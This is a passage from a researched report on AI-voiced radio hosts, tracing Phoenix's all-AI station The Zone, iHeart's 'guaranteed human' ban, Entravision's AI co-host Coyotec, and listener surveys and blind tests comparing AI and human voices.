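Some commenters on RadioInsight's Facebook post about the launch were also sceptical, particularly about using AI in a format that had thrived on announcers' connection with listeners and music. iHeartMedia, by contrast, was then promoting its stations as "guaranteed human". Under Ross's column, one reader quoted a joke from *Top Gun* about needing the number of a truck-driving school. Another, Sam Gavin, remembered The Zone from 20 years earlier and couldn't see why anyone would want "fake jocks" to introduce songs that were already stale then.

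Phoenix New Times noted that authenticity and personality had always been part of what alternative radio offered, and wondered whether listeners would accept Zelus's claim to be augmenting DJs. It also wrote that The Zone had to compete with Alt-AZ 93.3, a much more popular alternative station, and KWSS, a small favourite that plays a lot of indie rock. Listeners who disliked the AI hosts could therefore hear some of the same music on other stations.

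The main business objection on the forum was the signal's limited coverage. One poster called the station a toy or an experiment, doubted that such a signal could bring in meaningful advertising revenue, and thought the project made little sense unless an outside party was paying for it. Neither company has published the terms of their deal, so an outside party may have paid, but nothing suggests that one did.

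### A human manager in April

About three months after the launch, Zelus appointed Mike O'Donnell as station manager. Radio Ink joked that the company was "bringing in a human", but noted that the on-air format was still all-AI. According to RAMP, O'Donnell had started at 91X in San Diego, and at the original Zone he hosted a weekend reggae show and worked in sales and management. He later ran two other Phoenix stations, KEDJ and KKFR, and several in Flagstaff, in northern Arizona, then spent 15 years promoting concerts and festivals.

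O'Donnell's background suits the parts of a host's job that a voice model can't do, such as shaking hands with an advertiser or introducing a band from the stage. He already knew many of the people who had bought advertising on the first station. The announcements don't mention a show of his own, although his reggae programme would have been an obvious one to revive.

The appointment also suggests that Zelus was most worried about revenue. Ross's review had pointed to a need for a good script editor, but the company hired someone whose strengths are in sales and events. Cutchall said he hoped O'Donnell would make the station profitable, which implies that it was not yet making money, as would be normal after three months. Zelus and SonicTrek.ai may have improved the scripts without announcing it.

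O'Donnell promised more than good sales. He told RAMP that The Zone had always stood for identity, discovery and a committed community, and he told HMA Public Relations that the old station was smart and different. Discovery is the hardest of these promises to reconcile with the station Ross heard in January, where recorded stagers introduced the new music and the AI hosts focused on the hits.

### The sale of 97.5

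The Zone was apparently still running in the autumn. On 5 October, Ross wrote about it again in *Second Listen* (2026), the second part of a series on the year's newsmaking launches. The column also covered Country One and TikTok Radio, which iHeart had relaunched in March.

Two weeks later, Zelus was about to complete the $1.5 million sale of its station at 97.5. RadioInsight named the buyer as the Good News Broadcasting Network. Zelus renamed its pop programme Hot 103.9, and the Hot 97.5/103.9 website carried a banner reading "Reset Your Preset".

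The sale has no direct effect on The Zone's signals and, if anything, makes the arrangement safer. Without 97.5, KZON's main channel is the only full-power signal carrying Hot, so the company has a stronger reason to keep the transmitter that also feeds The Zone. Listeners who follow Hot to 103.9 on an HD Radio receiver will also find The Zone on the next channel, though probably few will look for it.

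The translator is less secure, because Zelus can switch it to another of its programmes by notifying the FCC. A pop station that has just lost a frequency is an obvious candidate. Nothing published suggests the company plans to do this, but losing the translator would leave The Zone as an internet stream with a small HD Radio audience.

After the 2024 purchase, Zelus had $1.25 million to pay on a promissory note. The sale of 97.5 would cover that note with $250,000 left over, if Zelus still owed all of it. The company's plans for the money are not public. The cash could give the remaining stations more time to become profitable. The sale could equally mean that the owners want to reduce their stake in radio, in which case an experimental station on a small signal might be among the first they sell or close.

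### More formats, but no other named station

SonicTrek.ai kept adding formats, and on 20 October it announced its seventh, Manna, programmed by veteran consultant Rob Wagman. Venta classes Manna as Christian Hot AC, meaning current Christian pop for adults. Radio Ink's *Rob Wagman to Lead SonicTrek's New AI CCM Format* (2026) describes it as contemporary Christian music, with songs and presenters chosen for each market.

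Manna was also available as an internet stream. Live365's *Manna.fm* page advertises "the energy of Top 40, the warmth of Hot AC", and its recent songs included tracks by Phil Wickham and Cody Carnes. The public stream lets station owners hear the product before committing to it, as Phoebe's did a year earlier.

The Zone still seems to be the only broadcast station publicly named as a user of any SonicTrek.ai format. There may be others, since a small station has little reason to tell the trade press where its programming comes from. But SonicTrek.ai has good reason to advertise new clients, and it announced new executives and formats throughout the year. The lack of similar announcements about stations suggests that sales have been slow.

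Slow sales would also affect the Phoenix station. With only a few clients to share its costs, SonicTrek.ai would have to charge each of them more or rely on its investors. If it closed or dropped the Triple A format, Zelus would need a new source of programming and might have no right to keep using the four voices. The simplest replacement would be to play the same kind of music without hosts, as 94.9 did before January.

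### Ratings and present status

Trade coverage of The Zone includes no ratings, advertising revenue or streaming figures. Nielsen, the main radio ratings company in the US, measures listening in Phoenix, but its public tables generally list only stations whose owners subscribe, so a station could be missing from them and still have an audience.

Even a published rating would be hard to interpret, because a low figure could result from the weak signal, the competition or the AI hosts, and a high one might reflect Constantine's choice of songs. Zelus could learn more from its own stream by comparing how many people leave during a break with how many leave between two songs with no host. The unhosted overnight hours that the forum listener described would be less useful for comparison, because different people listen then.

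The latest published evidence that the station was operating is from October 2026. As of early December, there appear to be no reports that it had closed, changed format or added human hosts, so The Zone is probably still on the air with its AI lineup. It is less certain that the AI hosts still introduce Sting as they did in January, because a change to their instructions could have altered every song introduction overnight.

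## How broadcasters and audiences have responded to AI hosts

Few US broadcasters have followed Zelus. In mid-2026, Radio Ink's *Entravision Says Its AI On-Air Experiment Is Working in LA* listed only AI Ashley and The Zone as earlier full-time uses of AI voices on American radio. That count is rough, because AI Ashley never had a full shift to itself and small stations such as WHLF are missing, but it suggests the industry is still cautious. The largest owner has banned AI hosts, another company has paired one with a human presenter, and Zelus uses only AI hosts on The Zone.

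### iHeart's "guaranteed human" promise

iHeartMedia formally banned AI-generated personalities in December 2025 and added the words "Guaranteed Human" to its stations' branding, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Entravision*. The company cites its own research. Radio Ink's *Caught in the Middle* gives the main figures: 70% of consumers use AI tools, but 90% prefer their media to come from human beings. Those numbers are compatible, since someone can ask a chatbot to tidy up an email and still want a person on the radio. But iHeart has a slogan to promote, and it costs a respondent nothing to say yes to humans.

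The promise still makes good commercial sense. Streaming services have the same songs as a radio station and often fewer advertisements, so hosts are one of the few advantages a station has over them. A blanket ban is also easy for listeners to understand, and it means each station doesn't have to work out how to label a synthetic voice.

The ban applies to what goes on air. Tom Poleman, iHeart's chief programming officer, told staff in late 2025 that they could still use AI tools for jobs such as scheduling, audience research, editing and show preparation. An iHeart host may therefore read out material that AI helped prepare, but would presumably break the rule by having a copy of their own voice read a script they wrote themselves. A listener who mainly wants to hear a host's own thoughts might prefer the copied voice reading the host's script.

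"Guaranteed human" also doesn't mean live or local. A host who recorded the whole shift on Tuesday in another state satisfies it.

### GeeGee Guzman and Coyotec

Entravision, a media company that serves Latino audiences, introduced an AI character called Coyotec in September 2025. Coyotec co-hosts *Al Aire y Sin Permiso* ("On Air and Without Permission") with Geraldine "GeeGee" Guzman, who has worked in Los Angeles radio for ten years. Venta (2026) reported in *Entravision Hypes AI Co-Hosted Morning Show In Los Angeles* that the show airs on weekdays from 8 to 10 am on José 97.5 and three sister signals around Los Angeles. Entravision describes Coyotec as curious, funny and able to spot trends, and Guzman as the host who brings emotion and knows the city.

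This arrangement avoids some of The Zone's problems. Guzman can correct a wrong fact or step in when a joke fails, whereas nobody at The Zone seems to have been listening when the AI host named the wrong band. Entravision also advertises Coyotec as an AI character, so the complaint about secrecy that CADA faced in Sydney doesn't apply. Guzman keeps her job, although a person would normally be hired as her co-host too.

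Entravision says the show is a success. Between March and April 2026, the show's weekly cume (the number of people who tune in at least once during a week) rose sharply in the audience groups for which the company chose to publish figures.

| Hispanic men aged | The show, 8–10 am | Hispanic market average |
|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | +75% | +4% |
| 18–49 | +59% | +6% |
| 18–34 | +53% | +1% |

Nielsen's measurements are poor evidence of Coyotec's effect, because the AI co-host had been on the air since September 2025 and was present in both of the months compared. The show did change in April, when Entravision extended it to two hours. If it was shorter in March, part of the 8-to-10 slot then carried something else, and some of the increase may have come from hearing more of Guzman. Comparing the months before and after September 2025 would give much better evidence about the AI co-host. Entravision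 presumably has those figures, but its announcement doesn't include them.

The announcement also leaves out audience sizes. A 75% rise could mean going from 4,000 men to 7,000 or from 100,000 to 175,000. Nielsen estimates these audiences from a panel, and in a group as narrow as Hispanic men under 35 who hear one show, a few panel members can change the percentage a lot. There are no figures for women. Over the same period, the station's overall Los Angeles ratings fell slightly, according to Radio & Television Business Report, though it dominates the neighbouring Riverside-San Bernardino market. Mendez (2026) concluded in October that there was still no evidence that Coyotec in particular had caused the growth, in *¿Incorporación de Coyotec, locutor de IA, aumentó la audiencia de José 97.5*, a report for the Spanish-language trade site radioNOTAS.

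Entravision expanded the show on 3 August 2026, when it began airing a version with more English on its Fuego stations in Sacramento, Las Vegas, Modesto, Palm Springs and McAllen, Texas. It lists the show from 10 am to noon Pacific time in the first four, just after the Los Angeles programme ends. McAllen carries only one hour, which matches the second hour of the others. Guzman could therefore present everything in a single morning. This is ordinary syndication, and it would be just as possible with a paid human co-host in place of the AI.

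Entravision still uses human hosts, too. In late October it announced a four-hour morning show with Melissa Rios on another Los Angeles station, Reyna 103.1, to be broadcast live from the streets.

### The case for an AI host with nobody beside it

Pairing an AI host with a human would use up most of the savings from the AI host. At a station like The Zone, with little advertising and a few short breaks an hour, the realistic alternative to an AI host may be no host at all. In that case, full AI hosting gives listeners some local notices and talk about the music, and it gives a presenter like Nicole Sandler a presence in a city where she would not have been hired.

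That is a fair argument for a station with no hosts to replace, if the talk improves the station, which some of The Zone's early listeners doubted. It's much weaker for a station with a popular afternoon host, because the owner would be giving up someone the audience already likes, and the software would need to be good as well as cheap.

### Where programme directors draw the line

Programme directors, who manage a station's music and hosts, would have to make these arrangements work. In July 2026, Radio Ink published anonymous answers from three directors on its annual list of the country's best. One would use AI for research, data and routine tasks but keep music and talent human. Another thought it unrealistic to keep everything human, but would not use AI where it would damage the station's credibility or accountability. The third said that "anything that touches a listener's heart gets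 made by someone with one", and uses AI every day for spreadsheets and analysis but not on air.

The three agree less than they seem to. The second director says AI can't replace "a news anchor, a reporter, or a talk show host" but doesn't mention music hosts, whom The Zone replaced with software from the start. The first wants music to remain human, but scheduling software has arranged playlists for decades. None of the three addresses voicetracking, in which the human host may be 1,000 miles away.

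Radio Ink had asked a similar question a year earlier, and *What Top Program Directors Really Think About AI in Radio* (2025) described the answers as ranging from cautious optimism to creative enthusiasm. The directors quoted in 2026 sound more firmly opposed to AI voices. Their views may have hardened after The Zone and iHeart's ban, but three answers selected by a magazine can't establish that. Programme directors also have an interest here, since many of them started as hosts and all of them have to face the hosts they manage. A director who refuses to put AI voices on air can hold that position only while the station's owner agrees.

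### What listeners say they want

In the first quarter of 2026, Edison Research, which measures podcast audiences, asked Americans who consume podcasts every week how they would feel if their favourite podcast host "started using an AI-generated version to host their podcast". *Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap* (Coats, 2026) reported that October that 66% responded negatively. Talkers' *Nielsen* gives the details. A third of respondents would feel deceived, about as many would be upset, 32% would be sceptical and 28% would feel betrayed, while 14% would be impressed, 12% optimistic and 10% fascinated. These figures total well over 100%, so respondents could apparently choose more than one feeling. The Talkers report gives no sample size and mentions no outside sponsor.

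Edison asked about podcasts, where an AI host is probably hardest to accept. Someone who has followed a podcaster for years would lose that person's company, while a driver who comes across The Zone loses nothing. People also choose a podcast largely for its host and a music station largely for its songs. But Edison's example resembles The Zone in that consent is not in doubt, since the host has decided to use the AI version, and most respondents still disliked the idea.

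Radio Ink's *Studies Reveal Growing Listener Disdain For AI Use In Audio* describes an earlier survey by Sounds Profitable, a podcast industry group, in which 47% of respondents said they would be less likely to keep listening to a favourite podcast if it used AI voices, including 28% who would be much less likely. Another 21% said they would be more likely. Opinion may be getting worse. Sounds Profitable's *How Do Humans Feel About AI Voices In Podcasting?* (2025) cites audiobook surveys in which the share of listeners willing to try an AI narrator fell from 77% in 2023 to 70% in 2025.

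People don't always do what they tell a survey they will. The sports host Colin Cowherd drew some criticism for launching an AI version of himself, but Barrett Media's *The Herd w/Colin Cowherd Reaches Record High in Q1 Edison Research Podcast* (2026) reported that his podcast then reached a record audience in the same quarter as Edison's survey. This is only weak evidence, because Cowherd appears to have kept hosting the show himself.

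The best-known survey of radio listeners is about playlists. Strategic Solutions Research (SSR), a consultancy for radio stations, held video interviews with 50 country music fans and then surveyed 1,500 who listened to radio for at least 30 minutes a day, three days a week. Radio Ink's *Study* adds that half of the 1,500 were women and that SSR matched the sample to census demographics. Media Confidential's *CRS* (2026) reports that 57% preferred playlists chosen by people and 10% preferred playlists chosen by AI, which is the source of the "nearly six to one" figure. Country Aircheck's *CRS* rounded the same result down to five to one. The remaining third must have had no preference or given another answer.

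SSR did the research for the Country Radio Seminar, an industry convention that has an interest in good news about human radio. The result is still too lopsided to dismiss, and it held among 18-to-24-year-olds. But about eight in ten of these listeners also used streaming services, where algorithms build many of the playlists, so their preference evidently doesn't stop them from listening to automated programming.

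This finding is, if anything, mildly encouraging for The Zone, because Dennis Constantine's taste shaped its music, which matches the more popular answer to SSR's question. The same survey is less encouraging for AI hosts, because respondents ranked live hosts as the second most valuable feature of local country radio, after the choice of songs. SSR's partner Hal Rood told stations that they get no credit for human programming unless they talk about it on air. Zelus did so with the slogan "guided by taste", but it also had to explain its AI hosts.

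Radio listeners also dislike AI songs. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to Jacobs Media's 2026 poll called AI-generated music on their favourite station a deal-breaker, according to Radio World's *AI With Caveats*. Those respondents come mostly from stations' own email lists, so they are radio's keenest fans. The Zone plays records by human artists, so this objection doesn't apply to its music.

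In a survey that asked more directly about hosts, the research company NuVoodoo offered a choice between two podcasts or radio shows, one with pleasant, natural-sounding AI voices and the other with less polished voices that listeners knew were human. RAMP's *Moneyball* reports that humans came first in every group, but a third of Millennials and about a quarter of Gen Z preferred the AI voices, and many people weren't sure. Usefully, the question makes people give up some polish to get a human host. But it also assumes that the AI host sounds better, and Ross's description of The Zone's song introductions suggests that this assumption is too favorable to AI.

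NuVoodoo's wording has not always been so neutral. In June 2023, according to another column in RAMP's *Moneyball* series, it asked more than 2,500 people about different kinds of host on a music station. A host broadcasting live from a local studio pleased 58%. The survey described the AI host as "simulating being human" and voicetracked hosts as "pretending" to be live or local. Both descriptions suggest deception, so people who reacted badly could have been objecting to that rather than to the technology.

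### What happens when listeners are not told

Surveys like these ask people to imagine an AI host, and many can't. An experiment can play them one.

Crowd React Media, part of the research firm Harker Bos Group, ran the most relevant study in May and June 2026. It recruited 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45 and prepared two scripts, a station promotion for a gas card giveaway and a Mother's Day reminder. Half the listeners heard Neil Wilson, a professional voice actor, read the scripts, and the other half heard an AI voice. None of them knew beforehand which version they had.

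Listeners could barely tell the AI voice from a human one. Radio Ink's *Study* reports that 59% of those who heard Wilson correctly thought he was human, while 55% of those who heard the AI voice thought it was human. If everyone else answered "AI", listeners were right about 52% of the time, only slightly better than chance. On the first script, 60% liked the human version and 61% liked the AI version. Ratings for credibility, energy and likability were also close.

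The exception was humour. The promotion contained a joke, and 33% of listeners found Wilson funny compared with 26% for the AI voice, a statistically significant difference. Ross has suggested that AI hosts work best as openly artificial comic characters, and Entravision gives Coyotec much of the humour on its show. If timing is these voices' greatest weakness, their comedy may depend on listeners knowing that the voice is artificial, or on a human partner who can react to it.

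Crowd React then told people what they had heard. Of those who had heard Wilson, 48% felt more favourable and 4% less, compared with 25% more and 20% less among those who had heard the AI voice. Disclosure therefore did the AI voice little harm on balance, but the human voice gained far more from it. This result supports iHeart's slogan better than the company's own 90% figure does, because the listeners had just rated the two voices about equally. The test was slightly artificial, though, since people who had been asked to guess whether a voice was real may have felt relieved to learn that it was, and ordinary listeners would not have been wondering.

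When asked how they would feel about a station that used AI voices, 47% of respondents said it would make no difference, 33% said they would feel less favourable and 21% more favourable. Radio Ink's headline accurately called the majority "unbothered". A station manager might pay more attention to the third who would think worse of the station, because annoying that much of the audience is a risk for a commercial station. Radio Online's *Study* notes that critics often wrote about trust and the replacement of people, and less about how the voice sounded. Some respondents accepted AI for advertisements and short announcements but not as a substitute for a presenter.

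The experiment tested imaging and a reminder, which a station might otherwise buy from a voice actor, but it didn't test a host. A listener hears an AI host dozens of times a week, and mannerisms that go unnoticed in 30 seconds can become irritating within days. The age limit of 45 also excluded many of the people old enough to remember the first Zone.

Other blind tests have had similar results, though some of their sponsors sell synthetic voices. Futuri, which makes software that SonicTrek.ai uses, worked with CMG Custom Research on a study that played pairs of human and AI voices to nearly 5,200 people. Participants mistook the AI voice for a human 60% of the time, according to Talkers' *Futuri*. The AI voices came from Futuri's own product, and the company is unlikely to have chosen its worst samples for a trade-show presentation.

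In May 2026, Edison tested audiobooks on 1,005 fiction listeners for Spoken, a company that makes audiobooks with AI. SSRS's *Surprise, Many People Prefer AI Audiobooks, New Study Finds* reports that the group that heard Spoken's version rated it more highly than the other group rated human narration. RAIN News' *New audiobook survey* adds that 61% couldn't tell AI from human narration. However, Spoken's productions use several voices. If the human version had a single narrator, as most audiobooks do, listeners may have preferred several voices to one, regardless of whether they were AI or human.

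A peer-reviewed University of Vienna experiment, *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (2026), also found only modest differences between human and AI audiobook voices. Listeners' age and gender had no systematic effect. Their general liking for technology was the best predictor of their ratings, but a weak one. The paper concludes that AI voices are a viable substitute for human narration from the listener's point of view.

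That conclusion probably applies better to how a radio host sounds than to the rest of the job. Listeners know that a narrator is reading an author's words, but they expect a radio host to have chosen the words and perhaps to have been at the concert the host is describing. Learning that the host is an AI can therefore feel like a deception, even when the voice was pleasant.

No published experiment seems to have compared human and AI hosts over whole shifts on a music station, though one would not be difficult to run. A broadcaster could play identical songs on two streams, one with a voicetracked human host and the other with a licensed AI copy of that host's voice, assign listeners at random, and count how many were still listening after a month. Telling half of each group whether their host was human or AI would separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the label.

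### Jobs

No presenter lost a shift at 94.9, which had no presenters before the AI voices. AI Ashley didn't take anyone's job either. Ross noted in 2023 that Ashley Elzinga was "replacing herself, not a salaried employee". He thought the real test for the industry would come elsewhere, and the Phoenix station isn't that test. WHLF in Virginia is only one small station, but it is a closer test because its AI host replaced a live morning show.

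However, the software that reads festival notices on The Zone could also read them at a station that now pays someone to do it. Voicetracked evening and weekend shifts are probably most at risk, because the owner already accepts recorded talk from someone who may never visit the city. Replacing one such shift saves little money, but a host who makes a living recording for several stations could lose a career as those shifts disappear one by one. Popular morning hosts look safer because they bring in advertisers and can truthfully endorse products they have used.

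iHeart's promise offers hosts less protection than it might appear to. The company's programming layoffs of June 2026 came six months after it banned AI personalities. There was no contradiction in this, because the promise limits what may replace a host and sets no minimum number of hosts. When a local presenter leaves, iHeart can use a recorded or syndicated one from another city, and listeners still hear a human being. The ban may have kept some jobs that software would otherwise have taken, but it can't stop one person from doing the work of five.

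iHeart was cutting hosts well before synthetic voices were good enough to replace them. When it dismissed hundreds of employees in January 2020, it said it was reorganising to take advantage of its investments in technology and artificial intelligence. One reader who commented on the programme directors' answers in Radio Ink trusted no promises and wrote that as long as iHeart exists "talent will be kicked out".

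Debt and weak advertising, rather than AI, explain many of the recent job losses. Lucy Ann Lance's long-running local talk show on WLBY in Ann Arbor, Michigan, ended on 11 November 2026. Lance attributed her layoff to Cumulus's restructuring after bankruptcy, Radio Online reported.

This makes it hard to count the jobs AI hosts take. An owner can dismiss a presenter to save money, run the shift without a host for a year, and then license an AI voice for it. Like Zelus, that owner could truthfully say that the AI host had replaced nobody.
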